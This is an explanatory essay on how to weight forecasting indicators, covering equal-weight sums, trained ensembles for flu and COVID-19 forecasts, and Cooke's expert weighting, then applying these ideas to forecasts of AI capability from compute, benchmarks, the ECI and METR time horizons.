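In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued for weighting indicators equally. He standardised each indicator, decided only whether it should raise or lower the forecast, and added them together. These sums predicted outcomes such as students' grades better than expert judges did, and they often predicted new cases better than sums weighted by regression.

A small calculation shows why equal weights can work. Take two indicators with correlations of 0.5 and 0.4 with the outcome, and 0.5 with each other. The formulas in the first section give them regression weights of 0.4 and 0.2, which explain 28% of the variation in the outcome. Equal weights explain 27%, and the forecaster only has to estimate whether each indicator rises or falls with the outcome.

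Now suppose she also admits three groundhogs, whose predictions are uncorrelated with the outcome, the two indicators and one another. Regression with a long enough record would give the groundhogs weights near zero and still explain 28% of the variance. An equally weighted sum of all five would explain only 13.5%. Equal weighting therefore depends heavily on a good rule for admitting indicators. Dawes relied on people to choose sensible indicators, and thought they were much better at that than at combining them. Someone who wants to admit odd indicators and weight them by their record can use equal weights only as a starting point.

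### Three flu seasons

Each winter, about 30 academic and industry teams send forecasts of weekly flu hospital admissions to the CDC. The CDC combines them into one forecast by taking the median of the teams' values for each quantile. This combination is "untrained" because every model counts equally.

Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, compared the untrained median with six "trained" combinations, which weight each model by its recent accuracy. They covered the three seasons from 2022–23 to 2024–25, with forecasts for the current week and the next three weeks. The weight of model m was

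wₘ = exp(−θ·Rₘ) / Σⱼ exp(−θ·Rⱼ)

where Rₘ is the model's weighted interval score over the training window, divided by the score of a simple baseline that repeats the previous week's figure. The number θ determines how strongly the weights respond to past accuracy. Take one model with a relative score of 0.8 and another with 1.2. If θ is 0, they get equal weights. If θ is 2, the better model gets 2.2 times the weight of the other, and if θ is 10, it gets 55 times the weight. Every week, the researchers tried a range of values and picked the one that would have worked best over the training window. They also capped each model's weight at 0.3.

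The training window was the previous two, four or six weeks, with a weighted median and a weighted mean computed for each. The table shows scores relative to the untrained median, so values below 1 are better than that median.

| Combination | National, 2022–23 | National, 2023–24 | National, 2024–25 | States, 2022–23 | States, 2023–24 | States, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
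| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.04 |
| Baseline | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1.78 | 1.37 | 1.35 | 1.66 |

The trained combinations beat the untrained median in 23 of the 36 comparisons. At least one of them did better in every season and at both levels, by up to 20%. Their uncertainty ranges were also generally more accurate for states. But in the national forecasts for 2022–23, the trained means scored two to more than three times worse than the untrained median, and all three did worse than repeating the previous week's figure.

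Frutos and colleagues suggest that training the weights can make forecasts worse when the best models change over time. A weighted mean is also vulnerable to a single extreme forecast. If a model with a weight of 0.3 predicts 20,000 admissions and the others predict 5,000, the weighted mean is 9,500, while the weighted median is still 5,000. The cap limits this distortion but does not prevent it.

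A forecaster would also have had trouble choosing among the six methods. After two seasons, only the six-week median had beaten the untrained median every time, both nationally and for states. Anyone who picked it for 2024–25 on that record would have done 8% worse than the untrained median nationally and 1% worse for states. The best national method that season was the two-week mean, which had done very badly nationally two years earlier.

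The 2024–25 season had several peaks and rapid changes, which may have favoured short windows. Longer windows may work better in stable seasons, but the forecaster has to choose a window before knowing what kind of season it will be.

For these reasons, Frutos and colleagues still favour the untrained median until one trained method proves consistently better. The median has been stable for both flu and COVID-19, and it works from the first week of the season. A trained combination needs several weeks of scores first, and it can't easily use the previous year's scores because the set of models changes. As a compromise for future research, they suggest starting each season with equal weights and moving away from them gradually as evidence accumulates. This shrinkage towards equal weights suits the problem better than their own method, which could shift to very different weights after two weeks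 of data.

Their caution seems right for a public agency, which has more to lose from a forecast three times worse than to gain from one 5% better. It is less clearly right for weighted medians. The two-week median averages 0.97 across the table's six columns, and its worst result is 1.10. If that lasts, it would be a small gain at a modest risk, but three seasons are too few to tell whether it will.

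Experience with COVID-19 in the United States was similarly mixed. Frutos and colleagues note that trained combinations had done well for deaths, where individual models were consistently accurate, but less well for cases, where models' accuracy varied from week to week. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million case forecasts and found that they were generally least accurate when case numbers were changing rapidly. In the growth phases of three waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell within the forecasts' 95% ranges. A model's accuracy in a calm month may therefore be a poor predictor of its accuracy in the next wave.

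### How many forecasts to combine

A forecaster might keep only the models that have done best recently instead of adjusting the weights. Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, using forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in five European countries, made on 52 dates between March 2021 and March 2022.

The first step was to build combinations of every possible size from the available models, using the median with equal weights. Larger combinations were more accurate on average, and their accuracy depended less on which models they included. Most of the improvement came as combinations grew from two models to four. Combinations of models of different types did not clearly do better than combinations of similar ones.

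The gain should level off like this if the models' errors are correlated. If n forecasts have errors with variance 1 and pairwise correlation r, the error variance of their plain mean is r + (1 − r)/n. When r is 0.5, this is 0.75 for two forecasts, 0.63 for four, 0.58 for six and 0.53 for twenty. Adding forecasts cannot bring it below 0.5, because averaging does not remove the error they all share.

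Becker and colleagues then selected the three, five, eight or ten models with the best scores over the previous four weeks, and combined them with equal weights or with weights based on those scores. On average, the combined forecasts were about as good as the median of all the models. Selection helped in some countries and hurt in others, and for deaths it more often made the forecasts worse. The clearest difference from the median was for cases in Poland, where selection helped, but the researchers found nothing distinctive there and think the improvement may be due to chance.

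Some small combinations did beat the full one in hindsight, but they were hard to identify in advance from a few weeks of scores. Becker and colleagues advise organisers to collect about four to six models and take their unweighted median. However, their data contained no models that were clearly poor throughout, so they can't rule out that selection would help with a worse pool, and a collection of unconventional indicators is likely to be worse. The finding supports equal weights among models that competent teams have built for the task, but it is much weaker evidence for giving equal weight to any indicator that someone proposes.

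### Cooke's method for weighting experts

The methods above need past forecasts of the same quantity, which don't exist for some questions. For example, researchers have asked experts how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, and the answer won't be known for decades. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method for such cases, which he calls the classical model. It tests experts on other questions in their field, whose answers the analyst knows or soon will, and uses the results to weight their forecasts on the original question.

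The experts state their uncertainty as quantiles. Suppose an expert gives the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each question. These divide the possible answers into four intervals with probabilities pₖ of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If she is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into the intervals in about those proportions.

Imagine an expert who answers ten test questions. The truth falls below her range twice, in the lower middle interval three times, in the upper middle interval three times, and above her range twice. The observed shares sₖ are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Cooke measures how far they are from the stated probabilities with

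D = Σₖ sₖ·ln(sₖ/pₖ)

For this expert, D = 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45) = 0.555 − 0.243 = 0.311. Multiplying D by twice the number of questions gives 2 × 10 × 0.311 = 6.2. If she were perfectly calibrated and the questions were independent, this number would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, and it would be 6.2 or more about 10% of the time. That probability, 0.10, is her calibration score, the p-value of a test of whether her stated probabilities are right.

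The score falls very quickly for overconfident experts. The table splits the answers outside the expert's 90% range evenly between the two sides, and does the same with those inside it.

| Answers outside the range, out of ten | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.002 |

An expert could score fairly well by giving absurdly wide ranges, so the method also measures how informative they are. The analyst takes an interval that covers all the experts' values and the true answer, with some margin, and finds the share rₖ of it that lies in each of the expert's four intervals. The information score for the question is

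I = Σₖ pₖ·ln(pₖ/rₖ)

and the analyst averages it over all the questions. If the whole interval runs from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and a more cautious one who gives 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23.

Each expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score. If the expert in the example always gave ranges like 30 to 70, her product would be 0.10 × 0.55 = 0.06. A colleague who gave the wider ranges and had only two answers fall outside them would have 0.83 × 0.23 = 0.19, and so get more than three times her weight. Information scores usually differ by a factor of three or less, while calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands, so the weights depend mostly on calibration. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test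 questions.

The method uses a p-value as a weight, and a perfectly calibrated expert's p-value is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If two such experts are equally informative, one will get at least twice the other's weight about half of the time, purely by luck. More test questions do not change this, though they make it easier to identify badly calibrated experts. The method is therefore better suited to excluding overconfident experts than to ranking good ones.

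### Tests of Cooke's method on new questions

Analysts typically set the weights and score the combined forecast on the same test questions, which favours performance weights over equal ones. The decision analyst Robert Clemen made this criticism in 2008. Using leave-one-out testing, he found that performance weights had no reliable advantage over equal weights.

Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights, and the expert in the example shows why. Her calibration score rises from 0.10 to 0.27 if we remove a question on which the truth fell outside her range, and drops to 0.06 if we remove one on which it fell inside. Before normalising, she therefore gets about four times as much weight on the questions she got wrong as on those she got right. The objection is valid, but the calculation also shows how much a weight based on ten questions depends on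 any one of them.

Later researchers set aside larger groups of questions, which reduces this problem. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies, setting the weights from 80% of the test questions and scoring the combinations on the other 20%. Performance weights had the better combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. They were less well calibrated than equal weights on the new questions, but scored higher because their ranges were much narrower. The combined score multiplies calibration by narrowness, and whether a higher score is better for a user depends on how much they value a narrow range relative to a reliable one.

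This is the best evidence for performance weights, although it comes partly from the method's inventor. It is consistent with the findings on economic forecasts. Professional economists tend to make similar errors, so the best weights are close to equal. Experts who state ranges often differ greatly in how overconfident they are, and ten questions can be enough to identify an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth less than half the time.

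### Cooke's method on COVID-19 models

In *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022), including Cooke, applied Cooke's method to epidemic models, treating each model as an expert. They used forecasts of weekly deaths four weeks ahead during 2021, from 22 models in 49 states, and scored five quantiles instead of three.

Most of the models were overconfident. For 16 of the 22, the median calibration score across states was below 0.05. The models with the best central estimates often did not have the best stated uncertainty. Two of the most accurate models were in the bottom third on the combined score, while a naive baseline, which repeated the latest weekly deaths, ranked third. Weighting the models by the accuracy of their central estimates would have favoured different models from weighting them by Cooke's scores.

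The researchers then compared three combinations. The first averaged the models' probability distributions with Cooke's weights, and the second averaged them with equal weights. The third was the CDC's own combination, which for most of 2021 was an unweighted median of the models' quantiles.

| Combination | Median combined score | States where the test rejected its calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Cooke's weights | 0.21 | 0 of 49 |
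| CDC median | 0.32 | 12 of 49 |
| Equal weights on distributions | 0.01 | Almost 75% |

Even a perfectly calibrated forecast should fail the test in two or three of 49 states. Colonna and colleagues conclude that Cooke's weights have a clear advantage across all the states. But they set each state's weights using the same weeks of 2021 that they used to score the combinations, so the comparison is not out-of-sample. The CDC, by contrast, published its forecasts four weeks before the outcomes. Despite this disadvantage, the CDC's median had the higher typical score, which is a point in its favour.

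Both unweighted combinations counted every model once, but the CDC's took the median of the quantiles and the other averaged the distributions. In these data, that choice affected the combined score much more than the choice between the CDC's median and Cooke's performance weights.

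## AI capability measures: which indicators have predicted later results

AI companies release new models many times a year, and researchers test the important ones soon afterwards, so forecasters of AI progress have far more outcomes to learn from than election forecasters do. But once the best models solve nearly all the tasks in a test, it can't measure further progress, and researchers replace it with a harder one whose scores mean something different.

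Forecasts of what AI models will be able to do rely mostly on five indicators:

- Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that went into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).
- Release date is the day on which the company made the model available.
- Benchmark scores are a model's results on fixed sets of tasks, usually the percentage it solves.
- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for each model. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimates it from 41 benchmarks together.
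- The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes its measurements in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Release date has the least obvious causal link to capability, since the passing of time does not make a model better. Companies spend so much on compute because it improves models. A forecaster who admitted only indicators with a causal explanation would probably include compute and leave out release date.

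### Compute against release date

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues compared training compute and release date as predictors of a model's benchmark score in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They tested six methods, three for each indicator. One of the three predicts the score directly, and the other two first predict a general measure of capability and then predict the score from that.

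One general measure is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. As in chess, a 400-point lead means a model should win about ten times for every loss. The other measure, PC-1, is the first principal component of several benchmark scores, the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models.

To see how a two-step method works, suppose that the best Elo rating is 1,300 and rises by 150 points a year, and that a model with rating E solves this share of a benchmark:

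score = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.015·(E − 1350)))

The best score is 32% now, and the two-step method predicts 82% in a year and 98% in two years. The method assumes steady growth only in the general measure, which has no upper limit. A straight line through the first two scores would give an impossible 132% for the third.

Pimpale and colleagues backtested six forecasting methods on 38 models from a public leaderboard. The most accurate method used release date to predict PC-1, and PC-1 to predict the benchmark score. The method that used Elo instead of PC-1 came a close second. Release date therefore predicted scores better than compute did, even though compute and Elo ratings are strongly correlated.

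A likely reason is that developers also improve their training methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much this matters with the equation

C = k·ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability on a scale explained below, F is its training compute, and b is the quality of the training methods. Their average estimate of k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. Better methods added about 0.3 units a year without any extra compute. Put differently, the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

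The estimate is very rough, ranging from no fall to a fiftyfold one. But if methods improve at anything like this rate, a weight for compute learned from old models will produce forecasts that are too low for new ones. Release date reflects progress in both compute and methods, but it would keep predicting the same progress if companies stopped increasing compute.

### The forecasts for early 2026

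Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo for their actual forecasts. They applied the method to three benchmarks for agents, which are AI models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems, Cybench contains tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, and RE-Bench contains seven open-ended problems in machine learning research.

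They forecast that by early 2026, agents with a simple set-up would solve about 55% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and agents whose developers had worked hard to get the best performance out of the model would solve about 85%. They cautioned that both figures might be too low, because the method did not allow for recent gains from letting models reason for longer.

The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, so the 85% forecast was about four points too high. The published scores can't be used to check the 55% forecast, because companies report results from their own set-ups rather than the simple one.

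An error of four points looks good next to other forecasts from that time. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, predicted 85% by the middle of 2025, and the best score was 74.5% (AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) lists the results). A survey of 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI, produced a median forecast of 88% for the end of 2025. The survey also covered four other benchmarks:

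| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% with a new OpenAI model, o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems. The median forecast was very close for two of the benchmarks and 20 points too low for Cybench. Epoch AI infers from the reasons people gave that some had not extrapolated the existing trend, and that others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test. Extrapolating the trend would probably have given both groups more accurate forecasts. Within months, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task in a 35-task subset of Cybench.

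The same people expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. So a forecaster can predict benchmark scores well and still be far off about AI's economic consequences.

### Doubts about SWE-bench Verified

In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported "a striking leap" in benchmark scores. The model solved 93.9% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. Models had gone from just below the 85% forecast to well above it in one step. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) notes that all the figures came from Anthropic and that nobody had independently verified them.

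The meaning of a score this high is also unclear. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems are flawed. If no correct solution can pass a flawed problem, a perfect programmer would score only 90% to 95%, and any curve that levels off at 100% will predict scores that are too high as results approach that maximum.

A model could also exceed the ceiling by remembering answers. The problems come from public code, so the solutions may be in its training data. *SWE-bench*, a set of notes on the system card, says that Anthropic used another Claude-based system to look for signs of this and concluded that memorised answers did not explain the improvement. Scores also rose on related benchmarks, for example from 77.8% to 87.3% on a version with nine programming languages. Memorising one set of problems is therefore unlikely to explain the whole jump, though all these benchmarks draw on public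 code.

Using a SWE-bench Verified score to predict something else involves a larger uncertainty. A commenter on *Claude Mythos system card preview* had a method for converting these scores into time horizons. By this method, the rise from 80.8% to 93.9% increased the implied 50% horizon from 6 hours to 34.4 hours. The commenter had never published the method because, without knowing the benchmark's real ceiling, "the derived time horizons could really be anything".

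### One scale for many benchmarks

Individual benchmarks cover only a narrow range of ability. GPT-2, from 2019, and GPT-4 would both have scored close to zero on FrontierMath, although GPT-4 is much more capable. Ho and colleagues therefore placed models and benchmarks on one common scale, using the equation

score = σ(α·(C − D))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A steep slope means that scores rise quickly from near 0% to near 100% as capability increases.

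GPT-5 has an estimated capability of 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, it should therefore score σ(4 × (2.65 − 2.5)), or 65%. GPT-4.5, at 2.09, should score 16%, and the original GPT-4, at 1.60, should score 3%.

Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models with 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared without having been tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models link the benchmarks they were tested on. The researchers dropped models with three or fewer scores and used the same kind of shrinkage as ridge regression. Adding a constant to every capability and difficulty changes nothing in the equation, so they set the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. They also set its slope to 1.

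The ECI uses this method with different units. When *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* was published, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 on the scale and GPT-5 at its medium setting scored 150. Epoch AI admits new benchmarks freely. In July 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced 13 additions to the benchmarks Epoch AI tracks, seven of which also feed into the index.

The slopes depend only on how well the benchmarks fit together, whereas the trained weights in the flu forecasts depend on a record of predicting outcomes. A benchmark that measures something irrelevant to real work would keep its influence if its scores rose along with the others. Ho and colleagues also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, much as a bad economy can count several times in the Keys to the White House.

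They checked the scale against METR's time horizons, which were not used to build it. Using about 60% of the models that METR had measured, they fitted a line predicting the logarithm of the time horizon from capability, then tested it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variance (R² of 0.85). Of the 38 single benchmarks, only 18 had enough models in common with METR's data for the same test, and their median R² was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than using the average.

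FrontierMath did better than the combined scale, at 0.97, but that figure comes from only about ten models, and the best of 18 small samples will often look good by luck. The test also has a weakness as evidence about forecasting, because a forecaster has to predict models newer than any in the data. The researchers chose the test models at random, so most of them probably fell between older and newer models already used to fit the line.

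### The trend and its change in 2024

The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The fitted line converts this rate to a doubling of time horizons roughly every four months.

Continuing the trend for three years gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028. Ho and colleagues translate this into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their formula gives about 17 weeks only if a week counts as all 168 hours, so the horizon would be about a year or more of full-time work.

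They also backtested this kind of extrapolation by fitting a straight line to the data up to September 2024. The line slightly underestimated the following year's models. They had deliberately chosen a difficult cutoff, just before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. All the models that set new records after that date were reasoning models.

Over the whole series, progress appears to have sped up around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A forecast based on the older rate would have been 0.5 units too low after 18 months, nearly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* later found a similar change in the ECI, whose best score grew 90% faster from April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons from October 2024.

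Changes in the rate of AI progress are easier to see afterwards than at the time. In simulated data, Ho and colleagues' method typically detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months. But it also produced false positives in 38% of the simulations that contained no acceleration. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag possible changes for further investigation.

### One capability or several

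Using a single scale assumes that a model's abilities rise and fall together. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) tested this assumption with data from a leaderboard that runs every model under the same conditions. The data covered 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks, which Zhu calls economic, imitate paid professional work or jobs that need several tools. The main tests used only the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks.

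Zhu first looked for factors, which are underlying quantities that would explain why the scores move together. The standard rule for counting them gave only one. When Zhu extracted three anyway, the largest accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks share. The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own.

Release date also explained about half of the variation in the main factor. Models released later tend to do better on everything, which by itself makes benchmark scores correlate. When Zhu removed the part of each score that release date could predict, the main factor's share fell to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this change runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, so it is unclear how much of the apparent general ability is a shared trend over time.

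Zhu then tested prediction by hiding one economic benchmark at a time and estimating its scores from the other 11. The table compares three sets of indicators.

| Indicators | Share of variance explained on held-out data |
|---|---|
| Release date and model scale | 46% |
| Plain mean of the other benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other benchmarks | 81% |

Benchmark scores contain a lot of information that the release date lacks. The plain mean did well here, as it did with economic and epidemic forecasts. Using three factors reduced the squared error by about a further sixth, with a similar gain on the non-economic benchmarks. The advantage reversed with decision-tree methods, although those fitted the data worse overall.

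The results support using one general score as the main indicator and adding others cautiously. The benefit of using several factors is modest and depends on the statistical method. Zhu tested this by filling in missing scores for models on the leaderboard in July 2026, which is easier than forecasting the scores of models that do not exist yet.

Ho and colleagues found that Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified than a single scale of overall capability predicts, and that several do worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models tend to show the opposite pattern. Which company is likely to hold the record therefore matters when forecasting a particular benchmark.

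### How the choice of history sets the forecast

The time horizon is popular with forecasters because it has no fixed maximum and its units are easy to understand. METR times skilled people on each of its tasks, which are mostly in software. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

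METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a horizon of 320 minutes. A horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, would be 31 times as long, which takes about five doublings. A forecast of when a model will reach it depends on how quickly the horizon doubles, and METR's estimate of that depends on which models it includes.

| Data used | Doubling time | Growth per year | Days to 167 hours | Date reached |
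|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | About 440 | February 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | About 650 | September 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 4-fold | About 980 | Summer 2028 |

All three rows use the same indicator and method, but the last date is almost a year and a half later than the first. Shrinkage can't settle which row to use, because that depends on which part of the record is still relevant.

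The ECI also sped up in 2024, so the change is unlikely to be a quirk of METR's tasks, which supports relying on the recent data. But the recent speed may be temporary, which supports relying on the longer record. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since. It attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, training in which models are rewarded for succeeding at tasks. Companies could increase spending on this quickly while it was a small part of their total spending, but the increase has to slow once it makes up a sizeable share. The post predicts that this slowdown will happen in 2026 or 2027.

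Early results have been closer to the recent trend. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview 134 days after releasing Opus 4.5. In that time, a horizon of 320 minutes would grow to about 15 hours if it doubled every 89 days, and to less than 9 hours if it doubled every 196 days. METR measured an early version of the model at 16 hours or more. A single model is limited evidence, and this one was at the edge of what METR's tasks can measure.

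### Corrections and the measurement ceiling

METR also revised its test in January 2026. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or longer, up from 14, and METR removed or repaired other tasks that were confusing or incorrectly scored. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, and every estimate changed somewhat.

METR then found an error in its statistical model, and a correction in March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Starting the forecast above from a horizon 20% lower adds about a third of a doubling, which is one month at the fastest rate in the table and two at the slowest. The choice of historical period changes the forecast much more.

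The shortage of long tasks is a more serious problem. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded test as "nearly saturated", and METR now considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. A horizon of 167 hours is ten times that limit. If a model reached it in February 2027, METR could not confirm this with its current tasks, so a forecaster could not use the result to correct the weights.

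New tasks can extend the range of time horizons that can be measured, but they may also make the estimates longer or shorter. Horizons estimated from WeirdML, another set of machine learning tasks, double at a similar rate to METR's but are almost four times as long. That difference is about two doublings, enough to move a forecast date by six months to a year. In June 2026, Epoch AI and METR launched MirrorCode, in which models rebuild entire programs and may work for weeks. It includes much longer tasks, but its scores can continue METR's series only if researchers work out how the two correspond.

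### How little the records overlap

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) estimates how the two versions of METR's horizon measure correspond, using seven models with results on both. For each doubling of the horizon on version 1.0, the horizon on version 1.1 rose by 1.2 doublings (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). A trend with a doubling time of 107 days on the old version would therefore appear as 89 days on the new one, without any change in the models. The new version may well be more accurate because it includes additional long tasks. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 models with results on both versions.

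This calculation is part of a larger audit that Costa published as a single-author preprint. He wanted to forecast AI progress from training compute but found that the public data would not support it. Of the 62 AI systems he recorded up to August 2026, 43 had an estimate of training compute and 26 had a METR time horizon, but only seven had both.

The gap results from what companies publish. All 35 systems in the sample with downloadable weights had a compute estimate, but none had a METR time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one from 2026. The AI Futures Project had the same difficulty when it graded *AI 2027*. Its best guess was that no company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, but it could not rule out that one had.

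A forecaster therefore has almost no data for measuring how much compute improves predictions beyond release date for the most capable models. Pimpale and colleagues could compare the two only because their backtest used models whose compute was known. Their finding may not apply to closed models, whose developers also spend heavily on training after the initial phase.

Costa also counted the sources of the 71 quantitative results in his record and found that 52, or 73%, came from METR's time-horizon programme. By a standard measure of concentration, the record is about as varied as one with two equally large sources. An error in METR's tasks or calculations would affect all 52 at once, as its statistical error did for the recent models, so they are not independent confirmations of a trend.

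The 73% partly reflects Costa's selection, because he set out to connect compute with time horizons and collected data accordingly. He acknowledges that his record is only a sample. A record built around the ECI would draw on dozens of benchmarks from many developers. The ECI also shows an acceleration in the same year, which gives some independent support to METR's trend. To address the breaks between benchmark versions, Costa proposes testing a planned set of models, from weak to strong, on both the old and the new version whenever a benchmark changes.

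## The AI Futures Project: combining time horizons, coding speed-up and revenue

The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when AI will take over the work of developing AI. The first milestone in its forecasts is the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

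No Automated Coder exists yet, so the forecasters can't check how well any indicator predicts one. Until August 2026 their model relied on METR's time horizons. They then added "coding uplift" (how much AI speeds up software engineers) and the leading AI company's revenue, and weighted the three methods by judgement.

The forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. If companies or governments slow it down and the Automated Coder arrives later than forecast, the delay won't count as an error.

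### From a time horizon to a date

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the time-horizon method, in which the forecaster extends METR's trend, guesses what horizon an Automated Coder would need, and finds the date when the trend reaches it. The full model replaces dates with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. The forecaster can then allow for changes such as a slowdown in spending or AI speeding up research.

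The AI Futures Project revised some of its guesses in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, cut the required horizon (at an 80% success rate) from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his colleague Eli Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

On a purely exponential trend, the lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. If another 11 doublings remain, enough to go from one hour to a working year of about 2,000 hours, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months brings the date forward by a further 16 months. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

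The shape of the curve matters as much as these numbers. If every doubling takes four months, 11 doublings take 44 months. If the first takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before, all 11 take 27 months. On the second curve the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, because the shrinking intervals add up to a finite total. But after three doublings the two curves are only about a month apart, so forecasters can't tell from a short, noisy record which is right.

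### titotal's critique of the 2025 model

One of the blogger titotal's central objections to the timeline model that accompanied *AI 2027* was its choice of curve. The model gave a 45% probability that time horizons would grow faster than exponentially even without AI helping with research. titotal argued that the data did not support this, that the particular curve was arbitrary, and that the model as a whole had very little empirical validation. The forecasters had also used judgement, instead of the curve they had fitted to past scores, to set the date when models would reach the top score on RE-Bench.

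Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes, dropped one of their arguments for faster-than-exponential growth, and apologised for circulating a graph that did not represent the model's typical output. They disagreed with titotal on the main points. They argued that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier for an AI than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, so the curve should eventually bend upwards. The curve fitted to RE-Bench scores levelled off at 0.5, although reference solutions reach 1.0, so a forecaster has to set the ceiling by judgement.

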